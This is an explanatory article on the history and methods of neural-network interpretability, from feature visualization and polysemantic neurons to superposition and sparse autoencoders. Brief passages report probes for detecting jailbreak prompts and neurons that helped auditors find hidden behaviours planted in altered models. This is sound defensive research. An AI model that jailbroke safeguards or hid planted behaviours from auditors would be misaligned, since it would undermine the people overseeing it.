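An image of two pixels is enough to show how this works. Let the left pixel $x_1$ and the right pixel $x_2$ each have a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let a neuron compute

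$$a = \max(0,\; 2x_1 - x_2)$$

The gradient is $(2, -1)$, since brightening the left pixel raises the activation twice as fast as brightening the right pixel lowers it. If the left pixel starts at a random value of 0.4 and the right at 0.5, each step of size 0.1 adds 0.2 to the left pixel and takes 0.1 from the right. After three steps the left pixel is at full brightness, so only the right one keeps changing.

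| Step | Left pixel | Right pixel | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The result is a white pixel beside a black one. Someone who has never seen the weights can tell from this picture that the neuron detects an edge with the bright side on the left. But the neuron also has an activation of 1 on a plain white image, which the picture doesn't show.

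The process can also stall if it starts from the wrong pixel values. If the pixels start at 0.2 and 0.6, the sum is negative, so the activation is zero, and a small change to either pixel leaves it at zero. The tutorial for *Lucid*, the group's software library, avoids this by maximizing the sum itself, before the network replaces negative values with zero.

In InceptionV1, the gradient depends on the current image, so the computer has to recalculate it at every step, and different starting noise can lead to a different picture.

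### Choosing what to maximize

*Feature Visualization* lists five possible targets. In the table, $a_{x,y,c}$ is the activation of channel $c$ at position $(x,y)$, and $z_k$ and $p_k$ are the logit and the probability of class $k$.

| Target | Quantity to maximize |
|---|---|
| Neuron | $a_{x,y,c}$ |
| Channel | $\sum_{x,y} a_{x,y,c}$ |
| Layer (DeepDream) | $\sum_{x,y,c} a_{x,y,c}^2$ |
| Class logit | $z_k$ |
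| Class probability | $p_k$ |

Most of the article's pictures maximize a channel's activation. A channel has a neuron at every position, so the image fills with copies of whatever the channel detects, as Mordvintsev and colleagues explained in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018). In the middle layers, where a channel may respond to something as large as a dog on a leash, maximizing a single neuron often gives a clearer picture.

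For a whole class, Olah and his co-authors got better pictures from the logit than from the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman had given the usual explanation in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), which is that a class can become more probable because the other classes become less so. Suppose Labrador and golden retriever both have a logit of 2 and no other class matters. The probability of Labrador is 50%. Raising the Labrador logit to 4 brings it to 88%, but so does lowering the golden retriever logit to 0. The gradient of the probability includes both routes:

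$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x} = p_k\left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x}\right)$$

The sum pushes the image away from every class that still has some probability. With the logit as the target, only $\partial z_k / \partial x$ remains.

*Feature Visualization* does not treat this explanation as settled, because softmax may also be hard to optimize through. It reports trying a remedy for that problem from research on adversarial examples, which seemed to work no better than optimizing the probability directly.

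### Why the plain method produces noise

On a real network, the procedure described so far fills the image with fine, high-contrast patterns that activate the neuron strongly but that people can't recognize. Running it longer may bring out some of what the neuron normally detects, but the noise still dominates, even with a carefully chosen step size.

Olah and his co-authors did not fully understand the cause. They thought an important part of it was the checkerboard pattern in gradients that Olah had helped to explain in 2016. They also saw a close relationship with adversarial examples.

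Later evidence supports that connection. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues trained networks to resist adversarial examples by using images that an algorithm had altered to cause as much error as possible. They reported that optimization alone produced recognizable features on these networks, but usually produced meaningless-looking images on ordinary networks of the same design. The noise therefore partly reflects how ordinary networks respond to images, so removing it from a picture also removes information about the network.

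### Constraints from weak to strong

To get a readable picture, the user has to favour images that resemble natural ones. *Feature Visualization* orders the methods for doing this by strength, from no constraint to a search through real photographs.

The weakest family penalizes fine detail. One common penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} \left(|x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|\right)$$

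The computer then maximizes the activation minus $\lambda R(x)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Blurring the image slightly after each step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress real edges. In the two-pixel example, the penalty is $\lambda|x_1 - x_2|$, so white beside black scores $2 - \lambda$ and plain white scores 1. If $\lambda$ is greater than 1, the best image is plain white and doesn't show the edge that the neuron detects. Tyka reduced this problem in 2016 with a filter that blurs smooth areas but preserves edges.

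A second remedy is to shift, rotate or resize the image by a small random amount before each step. A pattern that depends on the exact position of every pixel then gains little, but an ear is still recognizable after moving two pixels. The *Lucid* tutorial shows how much of the response depends on exact placement. For channel 476 of mixed4a, the score after 512 steps was 2,420 with no transformations, 1,853 with small shifts, and 1,196 with larger shifts, resizing and rotation together. These are single runs, but the user clearly gives up much of the activation to get a picture that makes sense.

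The strongest constraints short of using real photographs come from another model that has learned what photographs look like. For example, the computer can search only among images that a generative adversarial network can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear whether a detail comes from the network under study or the model of photographs. Engstrom and colleagues made the same objection to regularization in general, including random transformations.

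### Optimizing waves instead of pixels

What the contribution notes call the article's biggest technical contribution concerns how the computer represents the image. Instead of a grid of pixels, it can use a sum of waves, from broad ones that change gradually across the whole image to fine ones that alternate from one pixel to the next. Converting between the two is the job of the Fourier transform. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, wrote the 2017 method as

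$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

The computer adjusts the numbers in $z$, which describe the waves. The fixed numbers in $w$ scale each wave, with larger values for broader waves, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the scaled waves together to make the image $x$. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so broad waves are much stronger than fine ones. Because of the scaling, each step changes the image by a mix of broad and fine waves in roughly the same proportions as in photographs.

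A two-pixel image has only two waves. The broad one adds the same amount to both pixels, and the fine one adds to the left pixel and subtracts from the right. The original step of $(2, -1)$ changes the fine wave three times as much as the broad one. If the fine wave has half the scale of the broad one, the step becomes proportional to $(1.75, 0.25)$, and the fine wave changes three quarters as much as the broad one. Both pixels now get brighter at first. The new representation changes the path the optimization takes, but white beside black still has the highest activation of any image.

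Mathematicians call this preconditioning. In a deep network, it can also change the final picture. There are many local peaks, which are images that no small change can improve, and the route determines which one the computer reaches. "Differentiable Image Parameterizations" describes this as changing the size of the region that leads to each peak.

The colours need separate treatment because the red, green and blue values of a pixel also tend to rise and fall together. Olah and his co-authors measured these correlations in the training images and chose colour coordinates that remove them.

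Preconditioning began with Mordvintsev's finding that evening out the frequencies in the gradient transformed the pictures. Olah recognized this as ordinary gradient ascent in different coordinates. They could not tell whether it only sped up the optimization or also steered it towards more natural images. Ordinary optimization kept improving very slowly for as long as they ran it, which suggests that it might eventually catch up. But the new coordinates reduced the noise even without any other constraints. Unlike the random transformations, preconditioning raised the activation in an example from the *Lucid* tutorial, where another channel scored 809 after 512 steps with pixels and 1,191 with decorrelated waves and colours.

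For most of the pictures, the group ran 2,560 steps with Adam, a common optimization algorithm that adapts the step size for each number, at a learning rate of 0.05. At each step the computer:

1. padded the image by 16 pixels to avoid artifacts at the edges
2. shifted it by up to 16 pixels
3. resized it by a random factor of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05
4. rotated it by a random whole number of degrees, up to 5 in either direction
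5. shifted it again by up to 8 pixels
6. cropped off the padding

This recipe did not work well on later networks. Fel and colleagues found that on a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, the pictures contained far more fine detail than photographs do, however many transformations they used. They instead fixed the strength of every wave at its average in real photographs and adjusted only the waves' positions. In their experiment with 174 people, the revised pictures helped participants predict what would activate a network, while pictures made with the 2017 method did not help significantly more than having no pictures.

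Researchers still use the basic technique. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) uses the Fourier version to show what a model has learned from medical images. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), Szokalski and Modrzejewski adapted the method to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Reducing fine detail in the gradient improved or matched the result in nearly every comparison. But they had to start with an image that already looked plausible, because other starting points produced only noise.

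### Several pictures of the same detector

A single clear picture can still mislead. Channel 143 of mixed4a produced an image with eyes and downward-curving edges, and a viewer would probably conclude that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and his co-authors then generated several images at once, optimising them to differ from one another. Some had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but all of them had the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the channel broadly confirmed that it responds to this texture. One showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

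The reward for difference comes from research on artistic style. For each image, the computer first calculates how strongly every pair of channels $i$ and $j$ in a layer responds at the same positions:

$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} a_{x,y,i}\; a_{x,y,j}$$

The table of these values, called a Gram matrix, describes the textures in an image but not where they are. Moving a patch of fur from one corner to another leaves it almost unchanged. The computer writes the table for image $m$ as one long vector $g_m$ and compares every pair of images:

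$$C = -\sum_{m \neq n} \frac{g_m \cdot g_n}{\lVert g_m \rVert\,\lVert g_n \rVert}$$

Each fraction equals 1 when two images have the same mix of textures and gets smaller as their textures diverge. Four identical images would score $-12$, because the sum counts each of the six pairs twice. The computer maximizes this term together with the activation, so the images have to activate the channel in different ways.

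The method showed that a channel in mixed5a responds to several kinds of ball. It can also add unrelated details, such as eyes, just to make the images different, or divide a category unnaturally, mixing footballs with golf balls. For some neurons the images have no common theme, which raised the larger question of whether neurons are the right thing to study.

### Causes and things that merely accompany them

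*Feature Visualization* argues for generating images by optimization, rather than just finding the photographs that activate a channel most, because optimization can separate what causes a response from what often appears alongside the cause. The photographs for channel 6 of mixed4a suggest that it responds to baseballs, but the generated image shows stripes, like the stitching. Other channels that seem to respond to animal faces, clouds and buildings turn out to respond more strongly to snouts, fluffiness and sky.

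Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Learned Features* gives a simpler example. If the photographs that most activate a channel all show a dog with a tennis ball, it is unclear whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or both. Optimization that starts from noise should add a ball only if the ball raises the activation.

Someone checking a model needs to know what a detector responds to, because two detectors that behave identically in testing may behave differently after release. A stripe detector and a baseball detector give the same results if the only striped things in the test photographs are baseballs, but different results when a customer uploads a picture of a striped shirt. The 2015 images of dumbbells with arms are another example. An arm holding a dumbbell looks normal in a training photograph and looks wrong only in an image that the computer made to be as dumbbell-like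 as possible.

The argument is sound for an unconstrained image, where every change raises the activation. But unconstrained images are unreadable, and each constraint that makes them readable can add or remove details for reasons unrelated to the neuron. People also have to interpret the result correctly. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this by asking people to predict which of two partly covered photographs would activate a channel more. They were right 68% of the time with generated images, 66% to 67% with photographs or other aids, and 60% with no help.

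Photographs have the advantage that they can show what activates a neuron weakly or moderately as well as what activates it most. Olah and his co-authors used both photographs and generated images, as they did with the spoon.

Molnar counts more than 5,000 channels in InceptionV1's nine main layers, and more than 50,000 images if each channel also gets images that minimize its activation and a few photographs. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows all the channels. The pictures progress from textures in mixed3a to wheels, palm trees and houses in mixed4c, where the appendix recommends starting. In mixed5b, just before the final decision, they are "mostly nonsensical collages".

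### Lucid

The group released its code as Lucid in early 2018, and Google announced it in March together with notebooks that let anyone reproduce the pictures in a web browser. Lucid separates the target, the image representation and the random transformations, so a user can change one without changing the others. Visualizing a channel with the default settings takes one line of code.

Lucid's documentation describes it as research code maintained by volunteers, not an official Google product. It was never a finished tool for checking commercial systems. It did not support TensorFlow 2, the second version of the Google software it runs on. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, lists it as archived, with about 4,700 stars and no changes since February 2023. Other programmers adapted it for PyTorch, a rival to TensorFlow, under the name *Lucent*.

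### The reasons given at the time

"Feature Visualization" opens by describing a "growing sense that neural networks need to be interpretable to humans". It does not explain who has this sense or what would go wrong if networks remained opaque. It ends with the hope that visualization, together with other tools, will "empower humans to understand these systems". Google's announcement of the paper appealed to curiosity about what goes on inside networks and expressed hope that other researchers would use the techniques.

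Neither text makes a safety argument, and the word "safety" does not appear in the article, which had obvious opportunities to raise the subject. Adversarial examples were already a known weakness of image classifiers, but the article treats them as an obstacle to making clear pictures. Its argument about causes applies directly to how reliable a model is in new conditions. It comes closest to saying so when it remarks that methods based on existing photographs may be less helpful for understanding how a model "will behave on different data".

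Olah had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" the year before. Its other lead author, Dario Amodei, is one of 17 people the group thanked for comments, thoughts and support. This shows the visualization researchers were in contact with people who worked on safety, but it is weak evidence of why they made the pictures, since the same list includes Geoffrey Hinton and several specialists in visualization.

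The article concludes that feature visualization by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Researchers still needed to work out how neurons interact, which units are worth examining, and how to show everything a unit responds to. Four months later, Olah and Satyanarayan wrote on Google's blog that the 2017 work had been "missing something important", because a picture of what a neuron detects does not show how the network uses it to reach a decision.

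## Neurons that respond to unrelated things: a limit noticed in 2017

One detector in InceptionV1 responds to cats, foxes and cars. It is channel 55 of the layer mixed4e, one of those that *Feature Visualization* shows in several different pictures. The kinds of ball that activate another channel clearly belong together, but no obvious idea covers both an animal's face and the body of a car. Olah and his co-authors wrote that such examples suggest "neurons are not necessarily the right semantic units for understanding neural nets". (Papers on this subject usually call a whole channel a neuron.)

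Anh Nguyen and colleagues had already seen something similar in another image network. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), they described a neuron whose visualization combined a yellow dog with a bathtub no matter where the optimization started. They could not say what such neurons represented.

The pictures generated for the cat and car neuron contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars, all as separate things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, therefore rejected the idea that the neuron detects some subtle property that cats and cars share.

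### Neurons and directions

*Feature Visualization* suggested looking at combinations of neurons, which are directions in activation space, where each neuron's activation is one coordinate. A direction is a list of weights, one per neuron, and its response is the weighted sum

$$v \cdot a = \sum_i v_i a_i$$

If two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, and a direction gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the response along that direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A single neuron is also a direction, with a weight of 1 for itself and 0 for every other neuron. Researchers could therefore test whether the directions of single neurons are easier to interpret than other directions.

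Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found no difference between single neurons and random directions. They chose random directions, collected the test images with the highest responses, and looked for a common theme. On handwritten digits, one random direction favoured digits with a loop at the lower left, a theme as clear as any they found for single neurons. They saw the same on AlexNet, a classifier of photographs. But they judged the themes by eye and did not count how often single neurons and random directions had one.

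Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, did count. They used photographs in which people had labelled the pixels with objects, parts, materials and colours, for a total of 1,197 concepts. For each neuron, they marked the image regions $M$ where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these with the regions $L$ that showed a concept:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

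A neuron counted as a detector for the concept if this ratio was above 0.04. This is a lenient standard, because if the neuron and the concept each cover 100 pixels, they need to share only eight.

Bau and colleagues then took a layer of 256 neurons from a network that recognizes places and applied a random rotation to its activations, so that each new "neuron" was a mixture of the old ones. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotation destroyed no information, since the next layer could reverse it and give the same answers. Training had therefore aligned concepts with single neurons much more closely than chance would, even though the network's accuracy did not depend on this alignment.

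Olah and his co-authors found their own experience broadly consistent with both papers. Random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons. This was a good reason to start with neurons, but it didn't show that each neuron had one meaning, because Bau and colleagues kept only the best-matching concept when a neuron matched several. Their method could count a neuron that responded to both cats and cars as a detector for only one of them. Olah and his co-authors admitted in *Feature Visualization* that they had "almost no clue" how to select better directions, or whether especially meaningful ones existed.

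### What an inspector would miss

In March 2018, Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* called these neurons "poly-semantic" and proposed two remedies. One was to show several different pictures of each neuron. This warns viewers that the neuron has more than one meaning, but they still have to work out which one applies when it activates. The other was to rotate the set of directions so that each one responded to a single thing, which would solve the problem only if someone could find the right rotation.

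The article raised the issue in a section on whether people could trust its diagrams. It argued that a detector can be useful without being perfect, but that trust matters most when the stakes are high, "as in safety and fairness".

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a pet classifier relies on the background. The inspector finds that channel 55 contributes to the score for "tabby cat", labels it "cat", and approves the network. But the shiny front of a car also activates this channel, so a car parked behind a dog could add evidence for a cat. The label is correct but incomplete, and the inspector's report would not reveal the omission. Räuker, Ho and colleagues warned in *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of more than 300 works, that interpretations of polysemantic neurons are more likely to be wrong or incomplete. They added that other researchers had exploited such neurons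 to build adversarial attacks.

An inspector can also miss a feature completely. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in mixed4c that detects cars from windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several neurons that mainly seem to detect dogs. Someone who read only that layer's labels could conclude that the network no longer represented cars. If the inspector were searching for a dangerous feature instead, failing to find it would be very weak evidence that it was absent.

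Tracing how neurons affect each other also becomes harder. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the connection could reflect 25 possible relationships, and its weight does not distinguish them.

### Three features in two neurons

Olah and colleagues named this spreading of features "superposition" and thought it let a network store more features than it has neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish them.

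Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that very small networks learn to do this. Their networks compress a list of features $x$ into a smaller number of hidden values $h$, then try to recover the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max(0,\; W^{T}h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature. For example, take three features (cat, car and banana), each equal to 1 if the thing is in the image and 0 otherwise. There are only two hidden neurons, so the three directions cannot all be at right angles. They can, however, point 120 degrees apart:

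$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}$$

With $b = 0$, the results are as follows. In this model, unlike in InceptionV1, hidden neurons can have negative values.

| In the image | Hidden neurons | Before removing negatives | Recovered features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Car | (−½, 0.87) | (−½, 1, −½) | (0, 1, 0) |
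| Banana | (−½, −0.87) | (−½, −½, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Cat and car | (½, 0.87) | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A feature that appears alone comes back exactly, because its interference with the other two features is negative and the last step replaces negative values with zero. Two features that appear together each come back at half strength, and all three together cancel out. The first hidden neuron responds to all three features, so no single label describes it.

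This is worthwhile if the features are rare enough. Suppose each appears independently in a fraction $p$ of images. A network that gives cats and cars a neuron each and ignores bananas has an average squared error of $p$, while the triangle's is $1.5p^2(1+p)$. The triangle's error is about 66 times smaller if each feature appears in one image in 100, but ignoring bananas is slightly better if each appears in half of all images.

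Elhage and colleagues trained networks that behaved the same way. With five features and two hidden neurons, a network stored only the two most important features when all five were common. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the step that removes negative values, networks never stored more features than they had neurons. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was "very unclear" how much of this applied to real networks.

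Superposition also explains why the rotation proposed in 2018 might not work. Two neurons have only two axes, so if they represent three features, no rotation can give each feature its own axis.

But a neuron can have several meanings for other reasons. If a network stores two features along directions at 45 degrees to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, and a rotation separates the features completely. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes this case and others, though its author thought superposition probably caused a substantial share of the polysemantic neurons people observe. One reader suggested that some of these neurons might have a single meaning that the researcher does not recognize. For example, someone who had never studied thermodynamics might think a neuron tracking entropy responds to two unrelated things, heat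 and the mixing of gases.

### How much the researchers saw by 2019

By March 2018, the group had published a clear example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things, questioned whether neurons were the right units, and said that it did not know how to find better ones. Olah presented the ideas from *Zoom In* at VISxAI in 2019, so he had probably arrived at superposition by then. The idea also existed outside the group. In 2018, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues published evidence that the vector for a word with several meanings combines the vectors for each meaning. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives their example of "tie", whose vector combines clothing with the results of competitions.

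The Distill researchers seem to have underestimated the problem. The 2018 article said there were "natural ways" for its diagrams to deal with polysemantic neurons. Two years later, *Zoom In* called these neurons a major challenge that significantly limited what researchers could learn about a network.

Their choice of network probably contributed to this, since InceptionV1's neurons are unusually easy to interpret. Neurons in language models turned out to be much harder. When researchers used GPT-4 to write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model, the explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

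### Sparse autoencoders and their record

If a network stores features in superposition, a researcher needs a method that can find more directions than there are neurons. The main attempt is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, called latents, and then to rebuild the activations from the list. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the quantity that training minimizes:

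$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

Here $x$ is the original activation vector, $\hat{x}$ the rebuilt one, and $f_i$ the latents. The second term penalizes large latents, so most of them stay at zero for any given input. In the toy case, an ideal sparse autoencoder would recover separate numbers for cat, car and banana from the activations of the two neurons.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues used autoencoders to extract features from language models, and most of these features had one meaning each. Larger autoencoders in 2024 found abstract concepts and features that worked across languages, according to *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026).

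Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the method to the network where the problem was first noticed. Earlier researchers had found a family of neurons that detect curves at different angles, with some angles missing. Gorton's autoencoder found features that filled several of these gaps. It also split a neuron that responded to two very different curves into three features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. The third feature became weaker when Gorton increased $\lambda$, so it may have been a flaw in the autoencoder. Gorton described the work as a very early report and presented examples, not a systematic test. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the approach to deeper layers, including mixed4e.

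Sparse autoencoders did less well when researchers tested them on practical tasks. In April 2024, scaling them up was one of the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and that year Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released a large set of them for the company's Gemma 2 models.

In 2025, team members Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the autoencoders could help detect users who were asking a model for something harmful. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, which learns one direction in activation space from labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A single latent could not fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 latents fitted them but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Probes trained on activations rebuilt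 by the autoencoder did worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

Smith and colleagues decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They still saw some use in the method, which had helped them notice formatting differences that made their harmful and harmless examples too easy to tell apart. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler methods when looking for this kind of flaw in data.

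This comparison is somewhat unfair to autoencoders as an inspection tool, because a linear probe can find only what someone has thought to label, while an inspector also wants to find problems nobody expected. For finding unexpected problems, it matters more whether the latents are the features the network uses. Researchers cannot check this directly in a real network because they do not know its true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore built artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

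They also tested autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that these scored close to fully trained ones on several common measures. A good score on such measures is therefore weak evidence that the method has found real features. Shi and colleagues concluded that the features it recovers can still help people detect concepts or change a model's behaviour in particular settings. They argued that researchers have to change a feature and measure the effect to show that the feature explains what a network does.

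Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, considered it unclear whether current methods of this kind are good enough to deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss. They also discuss the risk that partial understanding creates false confidence, as it would for an inspector who relied on the label "cat".

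## "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" in 2018: between user trust and human oversight

A correct label for a neuron does not show whether the neuron mattered to a decision. On 6 March 2018, four months after "Feature Visualization", Olah, Satyanarayan and five co-authors published "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" in Distill. To trace a decision through the network, the article combined pictures of what detectors respond to with estimates of how much each detector influenced the answer. Machine learning researchers had mostly studied these techniques separately, and interface designers had made little use of them in their tools for exploring networks.

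### Pictures in place of numbers

The article treats a hidden layer as a cube of activations. Two of its axes are the horizontal and vertical positions in the image, and the third is the channel. In the layer mixed4d, a column at one position is an activation vector of 528 numbers, and a flat slice at one channel shows everywhere the network detected one thing.

People cannot make sense of such a column. Google wrote in the announcement that being told "neuron 538 fired a little bit" doesn't help even experts. The group's solution was the semantic dictionary, which pairs each activation with the feature visualization of its neuron and sorts the pairs by activation size. For a position on the Labrador's ear, the reader sees a row of pictures that starts with the most strongly activated detectors, such as detectors for floppy ears and fur.

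The group also made a picture for the whole activation vector at each position in the photograph and arranged these pictures in a matching grid. They scaled each picture by the size of its vector, so the pictures are small where the network detected little.

Olah and his co-authors preferred pictures to words because words lose detail. English has no common name for the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, but a network could have a detector for it. They also expected networks to learn some ideas that people have never had. For a network that processes sound, they suggested using audio clips instead of pictures.

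Anthropic researchers have since tried using words to explain the activations of language models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in text and another to rebuild the vector from that description. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the text must have kept much of the information. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to read, but they became more informative as training progressed.

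### Which detectors mattered

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of a network contributed to an output. The group used a simple one, which multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation:

$$A_i = a_i \,\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation and $z$ is the logit of a class. The photograph in Google's announcement shows a Labrador puppy and a kitten, and the interface compares the evidence for "Labrador retriever" with the evidence for "tiger cat". Each cell in the table below shows activation times gradient for the Labrador logit, using invented numbers for two positions and three channels.

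| Position | Floppy ear | Whiskers | Fur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy's head | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 5 × 0.2 = 1 | 6 |
| Kitten's face | 0 × 2 = 0 | 4 × (−1) = −4 | 5 × 0.2 = 1 | −3 |
| Total | 6 | −5 | 2 | 3 |

Fur has the strongest activations but contributes little, because cats have fur too. Whiskers count against the Labrador label. A semantic dictionary alone would list fur first and would not show either fact.

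The calculation is approximate because a gradient describes the effect of a small change, and the formula assumes that the same rate holds down to zero. Olah and his co-authors thought other attribution methods would work equally well in their diagrams, though they acknowledged recent evidence that many of them were unreliable.

Adding across a row of the table gives the attribution of a position. Researchers usually show this kind of information with a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that most affected the answer. The group objected that a single pixel means very little on its own and that a saliency map shows only one class at a time. They instead calculated the attribution of each position in a hidden layer to all 1,000 classes, and condensed the results so that one map could show support for several classes. Readers can point at a position to see which classes it supports most.

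InceptionV1's pooling layers made these maps noisy because they send the whole gradient back to the largest value in each neighbourhood. The researchers instead shared the gradient in proportion to the activations. If two neighbours had activations of 3 and 1, the first got three quarters of the gradient and the second one quarter. The group also had to cancel out checkerboard patterns like those Olah had studied in 2016.

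Summing a column gives a channel's attribution. The interface shows the channels that contributed most, each with its picture, and a reader can point at one to see where in the photograph it responded. The same formula works between hidden layers if $z$ is a later activation instead of a logit. A reader can then click on the floppy-ear channel to see which earlier detectors contributed to it and which later ones it supported.

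Researchers still find this pairing useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected single neurons in language models by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately altered.

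Both kinds of total lose information. In the table, the whisker total of −5 doesn't show that most of it came from the kitten, and the puppy's total of 6 doesn't show that whiskers there counted slightly against a Labrador. Keeping every neuron separate avoids this, but mixed4d has 103,488 of them. Even a list of channels can be too long to use. Olah and his co-authors estimated that a person would need hours to understand all the channels that slightly affected one answer.

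### Reducing a layer to a few groups

To make the diagrams small enough for people to use, the group looked for sets of neurons that tend to respond together. They flattened the cube into a table with one row per position and one column per channel, then applied non-negative matrix factorization. This method approximates a large table as the product of two smaller ones with no negative numbers.

A table with three positions (the puppy's ear, the puppy's neck and the kitten's face) and three channels (floppy ear, fur and whiskers) shows how this works:

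$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of the last table is a group. One combines floppy ears with some fur, and the other combines whiskers with some fur. The middle table gives each group's strength at each position. Fur belongs to both groups, which a list of separate channels could not show.

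Real activations rarely factorize exactly, so the computer looks for the closest match:

$$\min_{W,\,H \,\ge\, 0} \;\lVert A - WH \rVert^2$$

With six groups, $W$ and $H$ contain 4,344 numbers in total for mixed4d, about 4% of the original count. Each group also has its own picture and attribution, which show what it responds to, where it appears, and which class it supports.

Because negative numbers aren't allowed, groups can only add to each other, and one group can't cancel out a feature in another. Olah and his co-authors found that this constraint made the groups seem more independent and meaningful, though they summarized the activations less efficiently.

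The user also has to choose whether to factorize the activations, which summarizes what the network detected, or the attributions, which summarizes what caused its answer. The choice would matter to an inspector because squared error depends most on large values, so a summary of activations can omit a faint feature that decided the answer.

The groups apply to only one photograph, and the computer has to find new ones for the next. They can show why the network called this animal a Labrador, but they do not provide a general list of the features the network relies on.

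### Explanations for users and for overseers

Olah and his co-authors opened by giving reasons to interpret neural networks, which were to build confidence in how they behave in the real world, to detect bias, and to satisfy curiosity, but ended with the hope that interpretability would enable "meaningful human oversight" as well as fair, safe and aligned systems. They did not define oversight, but the word implies someone with the authority to correct a system or stop it. Google's announcement on the same day mentioned neither safety nor oversight. It compared the method to an MRI scan and called the workings of neural networks one of the most exciting questions in deep learning.

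Other researchers were working on explainable AI, which aims to give people understandable reasons for a system's decisions. A survey from the same month, *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) by Weld and Bansal, listed reasons for wanting such explanations, many of which concerned the people a decision affects. A patient told they must lose a kidney will want to know why. European data protection law, as Weld and Bansal read it, gave citizens a right to an explanation. Courts would need to know why a self-driving car had crashed. People were also happier with explained decisions and more likely to accept them.

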